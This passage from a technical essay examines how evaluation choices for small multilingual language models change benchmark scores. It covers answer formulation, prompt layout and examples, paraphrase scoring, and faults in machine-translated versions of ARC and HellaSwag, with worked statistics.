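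A cloze score above chance is also ambiguous. Word association may account for much of Pythia-1B's 63.4% on ARC-Easy, since the Easy Set contains the questions that simple word-matching programs could answer. The same model scores only about six points above chance on ARC-Challenge.

### Keeping the better score

OLMES reports the higher of a model's two scores, so a 1-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model can appear in the same table, each in the formulation that suits it. But scores in that table can then come from different formulations. On ARC-Challenge, OLMo-7B-0424 scores 66.9% by choosing a lettered option, 12.7 points ahead of Llama2-7B, which scores 54.2% with the cloze formulation. When both models are tested with the cloze formulation, Llama2-7B is three points ahead.

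The rule can also distort how much a model appears to have improved. From OLMo-7B to OLMo-7B-0424, the reported score rises by 20.5 points, while the cloze score rises by 4.8. A reader who sees only the reported score could easily mistake a new ability to answer with option letters for a large gain in knowledge.

For models near chance, taking the higher score also introduces a bias. Suppose that both formulations have the same expected score μ and the same standard error σ, and that their errors have a correlation of ρ. If the errors are roughly normal, the expected value of the higher score is:

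μ + σ √((1 − ρ) / π)

With independent errors, this is 0.56 standard errors above μ. If a model guesses both times on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge, its higher score would average about 25.7% instead of 25%. That score would exceed 27.1% almost 10% of the time, compared with 5% for a single guessing run. The bias is small on one test, but averaging over many tests does not remove it because it is always upward. It nearly disappears when one formulation is clearly better, as for OLMo-1B, which scores 38.6% with one and 25.3% with the other.

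*DCAD-2000* recommends a similar rule, which takes the higher of the character-normalised and token-normalised accuracies. The bias should be smaller here because both accuracies come from the same log-likelihoods. With a correlation of 0.9, the bias would be about 0.2 points on ARC-Challenge.

Lee and colleagues go further by training a classifier to choose a formulation for every question, which raised the HellaSwag accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 62.7% to 71.8%. They interpret such gains as ability that the wrong format had hidden. But the gains probably come from the classifier's access to the answers, because they list the position of the correct answer among its inputs. Llama-3.2-1B scores 25.1% on HellaSwag with letters, about what it would get by always giving the same letter. With that input, the classifier could pick the multiple-choice formulation whenever that letter is correct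 and the cloze formulation otherwise. The result would be 25.1% plus 62.7% of the remaining questions, or 72.1%, close to the reported 71.8%. The same calculation for PIQA gives 88.1%, and the reported score is 88.4%.

A safer way to choose is to run both formulations on the validation questions, pick the better one, and report only its score on the test questions. ARC-Challenge has 299 validation questions, enough to detect a gap like OLMo-1B's. If the two formulations score too close to tell apart, choosing the wrong one makes little difference to the score. Publishing both scores in separate columns is even better, because it also avoids mixing the two scales.

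### Testing the format in the target language

For a small base model in a language such as Portuguese or Nepali, the cloze formulation is the better default because the multiple-choice one often gives no information. Qwen3-0.6B-Base shows that this shouldn't be a fixed rule for every model below a certain size. Developers could instead check whether their model can use answer letters by testing it on a few hundred questions like the one about corn, written in the target language. Listing each question's options in four rotated orders would reveal a model that always gives the same letter, because it would score exactly 25%.

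Running this check on saved checkpoints, alongside ARC-Challenge in both formulations, would help explain the chance-level scores. If the model's ARC score with letters starts to rise only when it learns to answer the corn questions, the format was limiting its score. If the model answers those questions easily but still guesses on ARC with letters while scoring 35% in the cloze formulation, the cloze score may reflect word association more than knowledge of science.

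Neither result would show which formulation is better for choosing training data. To test that, developers would need small and larger models trained on the same set of non-English datasets. They could then use the measure that Heineman and colleagues used in English to count how often the small models' scores under each formulation correctly predict which dataset produces the better larger model.

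## How much wording and worked examples change the results

After choosing the cloze formulation, a developer still has many small decisions to make, such as whether a colon follows "Answer", which solved examples to show and in what order, and whether to write the template in English or in the language of the test. Researchers have measured the effects of most of these decisions on English classification tasks, and found differences from under a point to more than 80. The largest effects come from tasks that work differently from ARC and HellaSwag.

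### Layout

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts and kept the solved examples and their order the same. Across 53 tasks, 19 of them multiple-choice, they varied capital letters, spaces, line breaks, the punctuation after labels such as "Answer" and the numbering of lists. For each task, they drew ten random layouts and ran several models, including Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They counted the allowed answer with the highest probability as the model's answer.

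The median spread, meaning the gap between the best and worst layout, was 7.5 points. In a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every Llama-2 set-up. The paper's abstract reports a spread of 76 points for Llama-2-13B, but a wider search over 320 layouts found one of 87.6 points for Llama-2-70B. On a task that asks which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the colons must have pushed the model towards wrong labels.

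The spread is the gap between the best and worst scores, so it grows with the number of layouts tested. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected spread across ten layouts is about 3.1 standard deviations. The median spread of 7.5 points then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, which is a better guide than the spread to the risk of picking one reasonable layout.

When Sclar and colleagues changed one formatting feature at a time, such as a space or a separator, accuracy moved by five points or more in only 11% of cases. They also found that small changes did not lead steadily to a good layout. Over two successive changes, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as it would by chance.

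### Which examples, and in what order

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 possible orders of four solved examples with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, the same as guessing. Adding more examples raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation between orders.

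Most of the bad orders made a model give nearly every review the same label. Zhao and colleagues (2021) had proposed a way to correct the output probabilities for this kind of bias. When Lu and colleagues applied it to the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, accuracy rose considerably but still varied widely between orders.

This bias should matter less in the cloze formulation of ARC, because each question has its own answers and a general preference for one word affects few questions. Film reviews all have the same two possible answers, so a prompt that favours "positive" affects every review. The multiple-choice formulation of ARC has the same problem, because the answers are always the same four letters.

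More recent measurements show smaller effects. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined ten sets of examples with ten orders on seven English tasks, using models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 Nano. The average standard deviation in scores was 2.0 points when the order changed and 2.3 when the examples changed. On MMLU, the figures were 1.7 and 2.1. Two teams that test the same model on MMLU with different random examples would therefore typically get scores about two points apart, even with the same template and number of shots.

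Newer models are probably steadier. On AG News, which asks for the topic of a news story, Lu and colleagues found standard deviations of 4.8 to 11.9 points for models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues measured 2.7 points for changes of order with newer models, but they also used a different number of examples.

An order of worked examples that works well for one model rarely works well for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion one. But a good order for a single model is easy to find. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders on separate development questions and kept the best. On classification tasks, that order reached 99% of the accuracy of the best order on the test itself. A developer who tunes the order for one model and then tests other models with the same prompt therefore gives the first model an unfair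 advantage.

### How many examples

Masala, Ilie-Ablachim and colleagues (2024), in *OpenLLM-Ro*, built RoLlama2-7b-Base by training Llama-2-7b further on Romanian text. With the usual numbers of shots, such as the Open LLM Leaderboard's 25 for ARC, the Romanian prompts reached or exceeded 2,048 tokens, while some of their models had trained on sequences of only 512. They therefore tested several numbers of shots and averaged the results.

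The table shows percentage accuracy on ARC-Challenge, along with the English scores of Arkios, the English-Nepali model. Okapi is an earlier instruction-tuned model, and the others are base models.

| Model | Language | 0 shots | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkios (1.04 billion parameters) | English | 36.6 | – | – | – | 41.6 | 41.7 |
| Llama-2-7b | Romanian | 31.4 | 33.9 | 34.1 | 34.4 | 34.5 | 34.9 |
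| RoLlama2-7b-Base | Romanian | 33.3 | 35.3 | 35.8 | 37.3 | 36.8 | 36.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Romanian | 38.6 | 41.1 | 40.6 | 42.5 | 41.7 | 42.8 |
| Okapi | Romanian | 36.1 | 36.9 | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 37.5 |

The base models gain three to five points from examples, and in Romanian most of the gain comes from the first few. Between 5 and 25 shots, no Romanian score changes by more than 0.8 points. RoLlama2-7b-Base declines slightly over that range, perhaps because it was trained on Romanian text in sequences of 1,024 tokens, but the drop is too small to rule out chance. Examples matter less on HellaSwag, where going from 0 to 10 shots raises RoLlama2-7b-Base from 55.0% to 56.0% and Llama-2-7b from 46.7% to 47.7%. Five shots would therefore have given about the same scores as the leaderboard's 25 and 10, with much shorter prompts.

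On ARC, the number of examples also changes which model scores higher. Okapi is 2.8 points ahead of RoLlama2-7b-Base with no examples, 0.4 behind with five and 1.0 ahead with 25. The standard error of such a gap is up to two points, so the ARC scores do not show which model is better. On HellaSwag, RoLlama2-7b-Base leads by six or seven points with any number of examples.

The benefit of examples also depends on the scoring rule. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) shows this with ARC-Easy scores for Arkios and two one-billion-parameter models, one English and one Spanish. The templates are in the language of the test, and the normalisation is per character.

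| Model | 0 shots, unadjusted | 0 shots, normalised | Few shots, unadjusted | Few shots, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkios, English (10-shot) | 68.5 | 64.2 | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| English 1B (5-shot) | 71.6 | 66.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| Spanish 1B (5-shot) | 67.6 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 68.2 |

Without examples, normalisation lowers all three scores by four or five points. With examples, the loss shrinks in Spanish and disappears in English. This may be because solved examples show a model how long the answers usually are. A rule that works well in five-shot tests may therefore be a poor choice for tests without examples.

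Arkios also shows the risk of incomplete records. Regmi and colleagues earlier measured 43.4% on ARC-Challenge, using ten shots and 500 of the 1,172 questions, but did not record whether the score was normalised. They withdrew that figure after the full test gave a normalised score of 41.6%, and attribute the difference to sampling. That is plausible if the 500 questions were a random sample, because the difference would be about one standard error. The unnormalised score on the full test is 38.4%, about three standard errors below the old figure, so the old figure was probably normalised too.

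### The language of the template

*Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models* (Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues, 2021) compared English templates with native-language ones, using XGLM, a 7.5-billion-parameter model trained on text in 30 languages. On XNLI, a model must say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives 33%. The table shows percentage accuracy with native speakers' templates.

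| Language of the questions | English template, 0 shots | Native template, 0 shots | English template, 4 shots | Native template, 4 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 48.5 | 33.5 | 47.7 | 36.4 |
| Hindi | 44.0 | 36.2 | 45.5 | 40.5 |
| Spanish | 37.5 | 46.2 | 44.4 | 48.2 |

English templates did best on average, but without examples the Spanish template beat the English one by almost nine points. Each score comes from 400 questions and has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the large differences are real. Translation quality also mattered. With no examples, the score was 36.5% with a machine-translated Spanish template and 46.0% with a human-translated one. Adding four examples closed much of that gap.

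XNLI results probably overstate how much the template's wording matters for tests like ARC. The XNLI template supplies the answers themselves, such as "Yes", "No" and "Also", so translating it changes the words whose probabilities are compared. An ARC template adds only labels such as "Question" and "Answer". On ARC-Easy without examples, Janeiro and colleagues found that switching from English to Spanish labels raised their Spanish model's accuracy from 66.3% to 67.6%, or from 60.7% to 62.8% with normalisation. The Spanish labels made the first token of the answer much more probable and barely changed the probabilities of later tokens. They raised the probability of wrong answers nearly as much as that of correct ones, so accuracy improved only slightly.

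The two models were also trained very differently, XGLM on more English than any other language and the Spanish model on Spanish alone. A native template is the natural choice for a monolingual model. For a bilingual one such as Arkios, it makes sense to try both native and English templates on validation questions. *The Brittle Compass* (Harvan, Šuppa and colleagues, 2025), which tested mostly much larger models, found little difference between Slovak and English prompts. Slovak prompts were 1.7 points better for extracting place names, and neither language was significantly better on two other tasks.

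Templates that list options also require a choice of labels. Mai, Taleb and Elhagry's *HELM Arabic*, a leaderboard for instruction-tuned models, uses Arabic letters because this better reflects how people use such models in Arabic, but it does not compare them with Latin letters. For a small base model, the alphabet may make no difference. On Belebele, a reading test with the same questions in many languages, Arkios scored 24.0% in Nepali and 23.6% in English when it had to answer with a letter. When Regmi and colleagues scored the text of the answers instead, it reached 30.6% and 38.7%. The English result shows that having to answer with a letter was the problem. A tester who saw only the first Nepali score might have concluded that the model could not read Nepali.

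Even a serious error in a prompt may hardly affect the scores. The first version of HELM Arabic left out the passages that some questions were about. Mai and colleagues report that fixing this changed some scores only slightly.

### Whether small models are more sensitive

Lu and colleagues concluded that larger models' results vary less, though not reliably. Averaging the standard deviations they report for eleven tasks gives more detail.

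| Parameters (billions) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation (points) | 5.9 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 2.4 |

The largest model is clearly the steadiest, but the smallest is steadier than the next four larger models. One reason is that the smallest model was often guessing. On a task where guessing gives 50%, it averaged 52.1% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. A bad prompt can't lower a score much when it is already at chance, so stable scores near 25% on ARC-Challenge don't show robustness.

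Among newer models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, size seems to have little effect on how much results vary. Li and colleagues report slightly more variation in smaller models, but their figures for changes of order average 2.0 points for the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters and 1.9 for the five with 7 to 9 billion. Llama 3 shows the opposite pattern, with 1.8 points for the 1-billion model and 2.8 for the 8-billion one.

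Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten instruction-tuned models with 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters on five tasks, using four prompts for each task. Correlations between model size and spread across prompts ranged from −0.244 to 0.474, depending on the task, and none was statistically significant. With ten models, a correlation has to be about 0.65 to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. Models of similar size sometimes differed greatly. On ARC-Challenge, the spread was 4.6 points for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 37.0 points for Gemma-3-4B.

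Much of the variation in that study came from moving the instruction away from the text to classify, which lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points on two tasks with short inputs. On ARC-Challenge and another reasoning test, the same change raised or lowered scores by at most about six points. The usual cloze templates for ARC and HellaSwag contain no instruction, so they avoid this problem.

Small models may therefore be no more sensitive to wording and examples than somewhat larger ones, but the same variation matters more for them because their scores are closer to chance. A standard deviation of two points is minor for a model that scores 60%, but it is 40% of the lead over guessing for a model that scores 30% on a four-option test.

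### Whether rigid scoring is to blame

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested four open and three commercial instruction-tuned models with twelve prompt templates. On multiple-choice tests, they first compared the log-likelihoods of the options. They then let each model write an answer and had another language model judge whether it matched the correct one.

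Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion parameters, scored between 25% and 90% on ARC-Challenge depending on the template when scored with log-likelihoods, a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Across the four open models, switching from log-likelihoods to the judge raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. Human checks of Gemma-2's answers to a sample of ARC-Challenge questions support the judge's results. On 86% of those questions, the model was either right with all twelve templates or wrong with all twelve.

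The templates may explain the gap. One requires the reply to begin with "I have chosen option", and several number the options instead of lettering them. A model that follows such an instruction gives little probability to a bare letter directly after the prompt, even when it would answer correctly. Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar fault in their own work. When they asked for reasoning before the answer, ARC-Challenge scores fell from at least 70% to below 20%, mainly because their program looked for the answer in the wrong place.

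These cases show that a scoring rule can make results sensitive to the prompt when it conflicts with the instruction. A cloze test of a base model has no such conflict, because the template doesn't specify the form of the reply and the answer's text naturally follows "Answer:". Sclar and colleagues offer a better test of the argument, because most of their models were base models. In their study, 24% of single layout changes moved accuracy by at least five points when the output had to begin with the exact answer, compared with 11% when they ranked the allowed answers by probability. Ranking thus removed about half of the large changes, and the rest occurred even though no model could fail by writing its answer in the wrong form.

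A judge would also be hard to use with small base models, which often write poor answers. When Janeiro and colleagues had their billion-parameter models write answers to ARC-Easy after five examples, about 33% matched the expected answer exactly, whereas ranking the options gives scores of around 70%. A judge would accept more answers than exact matching does, but the scores would still depend on writing ability as well as knowledge.

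### The wording of the answers

Log-likelihood scoring also tests only one wording of each answer. A model trained mostly on Brazilian Portuguese gives "ônibus" (bus) a higher probability than the European "autocarro", so it may lose a point if the test uses the European word.

To measure this, Janeiro and colleagues trained English and Spanish models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters from scratch. The Spanish training text was a machine translation of the English, so each pair of models had seen the same facts. The tokenizers averaged about the same number of characters per token in both languages. The Llama tokenizer splits other languages into more pieces than English, and in earlier runs, replacing it with a Portuguese tokenizer had raised a Portuguese model's ARC-Easy score from 50.0% to 56.8%.

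They then tried a method called ParaEval, which has a commercial model write up to five paraphrases of every option, right or wrong. If option i has the wordings aᵢ₀, aᵢ₁, …, aᵢₖ, its score after the question q is:

sᵢ = max over j of log P(aᵢⱼ | q)

The model's answer is the option with the highest score. The table shows how many points the English models were ahead of the Spanish ones, with five shots and no normalisation.

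| Test | 1B, standard | 1B, ParaEval | 8B, standard | 8B, ParaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | 2.7 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

The 1-billion gap on ARC-Challenge is small enough to come from variation between training runs, but the other 1-billion gaps are not. To remove the difference in language, the team also translated English training text into Spanish and back, then trained another English model on the result. With standard scoring, this model was 4.4 points behind the original on HellaSwag and 2.3 behind on ARC-Easy. With ParaEval, it was 1.3 points ahead on HellaSwag and 0.1 behind on ARC-Easy.

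ParaEval closes these gaps without erasing the expected differences between models of different sizes. When the English model grows from 1 to 8 billion parameters, its score rises by 10.2 points on HellaSwag with standard scoring and 10.3 with ParaEval. On MMLU, it rises by 7.7 points with both.

Janeiro and colleagues also report that paraphrasing only the correct answers raised the smallest model's ARC-Easy accuracy by about eight points. They take this as evidence that the model had learned answers it had seemed to miss. That inference is weak, because an option with six chances at a high score will win more often even if the scores are random. The comparisons in which every option has paraphrases avoid this problem.

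The results are also less clear with the length normalisation that many developers use. With it, ParaEval reduced the gap between the billion-parameter models on ARC-Easy only from 4.3 to 2.5 points. Some of the remaining gap may be real, since a machine translation of 60 billion tokens is bound to lose some information.

### Scores, rankings and what would settle the dispute

The choice of prompt distorts a comparison only if it affects the models differently, and several results suggest that it does. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between how well different example orders worked for GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters and how well they worked for the 175-billion-parameter version. Sclar and colleagues started with prompt layouts in which one of two models led by at least two points, then switched to another layout. After 14% of these switches, the other model led by at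 least two points, both for Llama-2-13B against Llama-2-70B and for Llama-2-7B against Falcon-7B. For the first pair, the leads before and after the switch were both statistically significant in 76% of these reversals, or about one in nine of all switches.

Janeiro and colleagues cite two studies in which prompt changes also altered how models ranked. Alzahrani and colleagues (2024) found that rewording questions and reordering options made leaderboard rankings unstable. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changing a prompt without changing its meaning reversed the order of models in most comparisons.

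We can roughly estimate from these studies how much the gap between two models varies with the prompt. If each model's score has a standard deviation of 2.0 to 2.4 points and the two vary independently, the gap has a standard deviation of about 3 points. That would make a single prompt too unreliable for most comparisons of small models on ARC-Challenge. But the estimate comes from English tasks, many of which have fixed labels. Gu and colleagues usually found shifts of less than a point when they averaged over four cloze prompts, so the figure for cloze tests may be well below 3 points.

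Running the Portuguese models on ARC and HellaSwag with about 20 prompts each would replace this estimate with a measurement. Developers could also test the argument about rigid scoring by scoring every run twice, once with the original options and once with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. Paraphrases roughly triple the number of tokens to process, which is manageable for models of this size.

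If the rigid wording of answers causes most of the instability, the gaps between models should vary much less when paraphrases are used. If they vary as much as before, the models do respond differently to layout and examples, and developers would need to average over prompts. The experiment should include two checkpoints of one model, taken far apart in its training. The later checkpoint should stay ahead under both kinds of scoring. If it doesn't, the paraphrases are hiding real progress.

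## Whether translated tests measure the same ability

A Portuguese ARC question tests science only if it keeps the meaning of the English original and has exactly one correct answer. Most non-English scores on ARC and HellaSwag come from machine translations, which can break either or both of these conditions. Averaging over prompts does not correct translation errors.

### Okapi and EU20

Many of these translations come from two collections. Lai and colleagues created the older one, Okapi, in 2023. They used ChatGPT to translate ARC, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and MMLU into 26 languages, according to *Multilingual European Language Models* (Barth and Rehm, 2025). The same project also trained chat models, including the Romanian one that Masala and colleagues tested.

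Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2024) created the other collection, EU20, in *Towards Cross-Lingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*. They used DeepL to translate the same four tests and a set of maths problems into 20 European languages, including Portuguese. EU20 has a single ARC score covering the test questions of both ARC sets, so its ARC scores are not comparable with ARC-Challenge scores.

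The EU20 team gave DeepL each HellaSwag description together with its endings, because endings translated separately can stop fitting the description grammatically. In one item, the description of a cartoon breaks off after "two men", and one ending is "fight robots of evil and ends with a to be continued". Translated into German without the description, this ending starts with "Kampfroboter des Bösen" ("combat robots of evil"). Two other endings have verbs in a position that cannot follow "zwei Männer" ("two men"). Only the fourth ending, in which the men appear in close-up putting the shot, still continues the sentence, so a model could choose it on grammar alone. When DeepL had the whole item, all four endings fitted.

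No human translators checked EU20 before its release. The team used COMET, a program that estimates translation quality, and inspected the texts with low scores. Some answer options were missing or still in English. The error rate reached 2.3% on HellaSwag and 1.8% on ARC.

Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, later examined EU20 more thoroughly, again with automatic methods. The correct answers were all still in the right positions, but they found other faults:

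- In 327 of the 10,042 HellaSwag items, at least one language had empty answer options.
- The solved examples for ARC mixed Easy and Challenge questions in every language except English, where they matched the set under test. Few-shot scores in English and other languages therefore come from slightly different tests.
- The solved examples for HellaSwag came from 99 of the test's own questions, so a question could appear in its own prompt. This is rare enough to add at most 0.08 points.

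Three language models also marked translation errors, and a judgement counted when at least two of them agreed. By this measure, 72.6% of the ARC items and 19.3% of the HellaSwag items were free of errors. Most of the HellaSwag errors were mistranslations that the models rated as major.

The HellaSwag figure probably overstates the damage, because the English items already contain so much bad grammar and nonsense that even a faithful translation can look like a mistake. No human confirmed the judgements on HellaSwag. Thellmann and colleagues published a repaired EU20 in 2026 but did not rerun any models on it, so their check does not show how much the faults changed the scores.

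### How a translation fault changes a log-likelihood score

Some school science questions are unfinished sentences, and in many languages the end of the question has to agree grammatically with the answer. In Portuguese, "by the" is "pelo" before a masculine noun and "pela" before a feminine one. English uses "by the" for both, so a program that translates the question without its options has to pick one form. The table shows two invented questions that both have the masculine options "Sol" (Sun) and "vento" (wind) and the feminine options "Lua" (Moon) and "chuva" (rain).

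| Question | Options that fit "pelo" | Correct answer | Accuracy from grammar and guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A Terra é aquecida principalmente pelo" (The Earth is heated mainly by the) | Sol, vento | Sol | 50% |
| "As marés são causadas principalmente pelo" (Tides are caused mainly by the) | Sol, vento | Lua | 0% |

In the question about heat, "pelo" rules out "Lua" and "chuva" by grammar alone, which doubles the chance of a correct answer for a model that is good at Portuguese but not at science. In the question about tides, "pelo" rules out the correct answer, so a model that is good at both may lose the point because of its Portuguese. The label "Resposta:" between question and answer in the ARC template probably weakens this effect, but HellaSwag prompts often have no such label.

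If the choice between "pelo" and "pela" were random, the gains and losses would cancel out for a model that only guesses. But a good translation program may choose the form that fits the most likely answer, which gives the answer away. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, found a case of this in MuBench, a collection of tests in 61 languages. In a Ukrainian item from the pronoun test WinoGrande, wine could ruin a bed and a blanket, and the model has to say which one was not ruined. The Ukrainian verb has a neuter ending, which matches "bed" (neuter) but not "blanket" (feminine), so the answer has to be the bed. The EU20 team left WinoGrande out for this reason.

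The best fix for the Portuguese questions is to move the article into the options, giving "pelo Sol" and "pela Lua". This requires translating the question and options together. Yukhymenko and colleagues instead wrote all the possible verb endings into the Ukrainian sentence, separated by slashes. That removes the clue but produces text no one would write, which makes it a poor fit for log-likelihood scoring.

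Other translation faults also affect log-likelihoods directly. An option left in English is improbable after a Portuguese question, so a model will tend to reject it even when it is correct. An empty option has no tokens, so its log-likelihood is zero, which is higher than that of any real answer. The unadjusted rule therefore selects it, while a rule that adjusts for length has to divide by zero. If the harness puts a space before each option, it scores the space instead. Capital letters can also matter. In a Latvian question from *LAG-MMLU*, a study of MMLU in two less-resourced languages, the machine translation capitalised the three wrong answers but not the correct one.

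### The case for translation and the case for native tests

Supporters of translation want the same questions in every language. Thellmann and colleagues argue in the EU20 paper that writing a separate test for each language is slow and expensive, and that the results vary too much to compare. A translated test can cover 20 languages at once, and a team can translate a new one when the old one becomes too easy for models. If a language has no science test of its own, the realistic alternative to a translated test is often no test.

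Barth and Rehm object that this comparability is only apparent. A single mistranslated answer option changes the whole problem, and without human checks no one can guarantee that a question is still the same in both languages. They also warn of translationese, the traces of the source language that make a translation read unnaturally. These traces should usually make a test harder, though a model trained on such text might benefit from them.

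Even a perfect translation can test the wrong knowledge. One MMLU question asks what kind of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492 according to the nursery rhyme. The answer, "blue", is obvious to many Americans but arbitrary to most other people. In Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, annotators labeled questions as culturally sensitive or not, so that developers can score the two groups separately. But according to Yukhymenko and colleagues, people corrected only about 20% of its machine translations, and the translation program had translated questions and answers separately. ARC probably has fewer culture-bound questions than MMLU, because the properties of minerals are the same everywhere. HellaSwag describes everyday activities, which differ more between countries.

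Supporters of native tests consider local knowledge part of the ability they want to measure. *Global PIQA* argues that commonsense consists of what most people in a community know, so it cannot be fully translated from English. More than 350 researchers wrote questions in their own languages, each with one right and one wrong answer. They were asked to make the wrong answers similar to the right ones and not absurd. Of the 146 groups, 128 wrote their questions without language models. Two groups that started from machine-written drafts reported keeping 15% and 22% of them. In the final native part, about 60% of the questions involve local food, customs or other cultural knowledge. Where possible, *Global PIQA* also excludes questions whose two answers differ much in length, which helps with log-likelihood scoring.

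The native part is small, though, with exactly 100 questions per language. The test would need about 600 questions for a five-point gap between two models that score about 75% to exceed two standard errors, or somewhat fewer with a paired test. The native questions also cannot show whether a model is better in one language than in another, because the questions differ between languages. The team therefore added 103 questions with little cultural content, translated them into 131 language varieties and had native speakers check the translations.

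CALAME-PT, the native Portuguese last-word test, has no answer options, so it has no wrong endings for translation to spoil. But a native test is not necessarily more informative. When Corrêa and colleagues compared training texts, CALAME-PT separated the models much less than translated ARC-Challenge did. It also measures little science knowledge. Brazil has native exam questions, but small models tend to score near chance on them. The main gap in testing small Portuguese models is a native science test that is easy enough for them.

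### What a better translation changes

Yukhymenko and colleagues measured how much translation quality affects scores by retranslating the tests. For ARC and HellaSwag, a language model translated each question together with its options several times, then combined the best parts into one version. They ran four instruction-tuned models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on the old and new translations. Scores rose by an average of 2.35 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.63 on HellaSwag. The table shows the Ukrainian results in per cent.

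| Model | ARC-Challenge, old | ARC-Challenge, new | HellaSwag, old | HellaSwag, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.0 | 51.7 | 62.5 | 68.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.7 | 45.3 | 52.8 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6 | 43.1 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4 | 44.8 | 52.0 | 54.0 |

The averages hide large differences between languages. On HellaSwag, the gain was about 4 points in Ukrainian, less than 2 in Bulgarian and nothing in Romanian.

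The team treats higher scores as further evidence that the new translations are better. This is risky because a translation that gives away answers also raises scores. The team had made the old Bulgarian version itself with help from professional translators, yet the models scored about 2.5 points higher on the new ARC-Challenge. On MMLU, three of the four models did better on the old version. Text written by one language model may be easier for another to predict than text written by a person. Still, the examples of bad grammar in the old Ukrainian HellaSwag suggest that much of the gain there comes from better translation.

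Gemma-3-12B came first with both translations in every language, but the order of some weaker models depended on the translation. In Ukrainian, Qwen3-8B was 1.2 points behind Llama-3.1-8B on the old translation of ARC-Challenge and 1.7 points ahead on the new one. In Slovak, Qwen3-8B was ahead on the old translation and behind on the new one.

Chance can explain these swaps on ARC-Challenge. When the EU20 team compared models' answers on EU20 and Okapi, 22.6% of the answers were right in one translation and wrong in the other. If such changes are random, they move a model's score on 1,172 questions by about:

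√(0.226 / 1172) = 1.4 percentage points

The gap between two models then moves by about 2 points (1.4 × √2). In Yukhymenko and colleagues' study, the models' gains within a language also have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on ARC-Challenge. A new translation therefore seems to shift all the models' scores together and add some noise, much as a new set of questions would.

On Ukrainian HellaSwag, by contrast, the new translation raised scores by 2.0 to 6.2 points. Random changes should move a score by only 0.5 points, because the test has about 10,000 questions. The new translation also widened the gap between the best and worst models from 10.5 points to 14.7. A bad translation can therefore hide real differences between models as well as lower their scores.

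### Human editing in Latvian and Giriama

In *LAG-MMLU*, Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) translated 112 MMLU questions into Latvian with a free online service and had a fluent speaker correct the result. Six leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, averaged 71.3% on the raw translation and 74.3% on the edited one. The difference was not statistically significant, and the team concluded that machine translation may be good enough for comparing models in a language like Latvian.

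The study is too small to show that editing makes no difference. Treating all 672 answers to each version as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 8, which includes the gains from retranslating ARC-Challenge. The ranking supports the team's conclusion better, since the six models came in the same order on both versions.

Translation systems kept mistaking Giriama, a Bantu language with about 700,000 speakers in Kenya, for Swahili, so a native speaker translated the questions by hand and there was no usable machine translation to compare. The models averaged 47.6% in Giriama and 83.6% in English. Some of that gap may come from the test, because Giriama lacks established words for many technical terms and no second translator checked the work.

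Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Translation for Expanding Multilingual Benchmarks*, machine-translated four tests that already had human translations, including two commonsense tests. Scores on the two versions differed by only one to three points on average, but some differences were much larger. On a test of choosing the right ending to a story, the 13-billion-parameter model Aya scored 94% in Spanish with either translation. In Russian, it scored 90% with the human translation and 82% with the machine translation. Its Russian therefore seems 4 points worse than its Spanish when tested with the human translations, and 12 points worse with the machine translations.

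### Agreement with human judgement

Another way to judge a test is to check whether it ranks models as users do. In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the test scores of 30 models with votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. In Chinese, the rank correlation with the votes was 0.68 for CMMLU, which consists of original Chinese exam questions, compared with 0.47 for a machine translation of MMLU and 0.49 for Global-MMLU. Wu and colleagues conclude that translating English tests is not enough.

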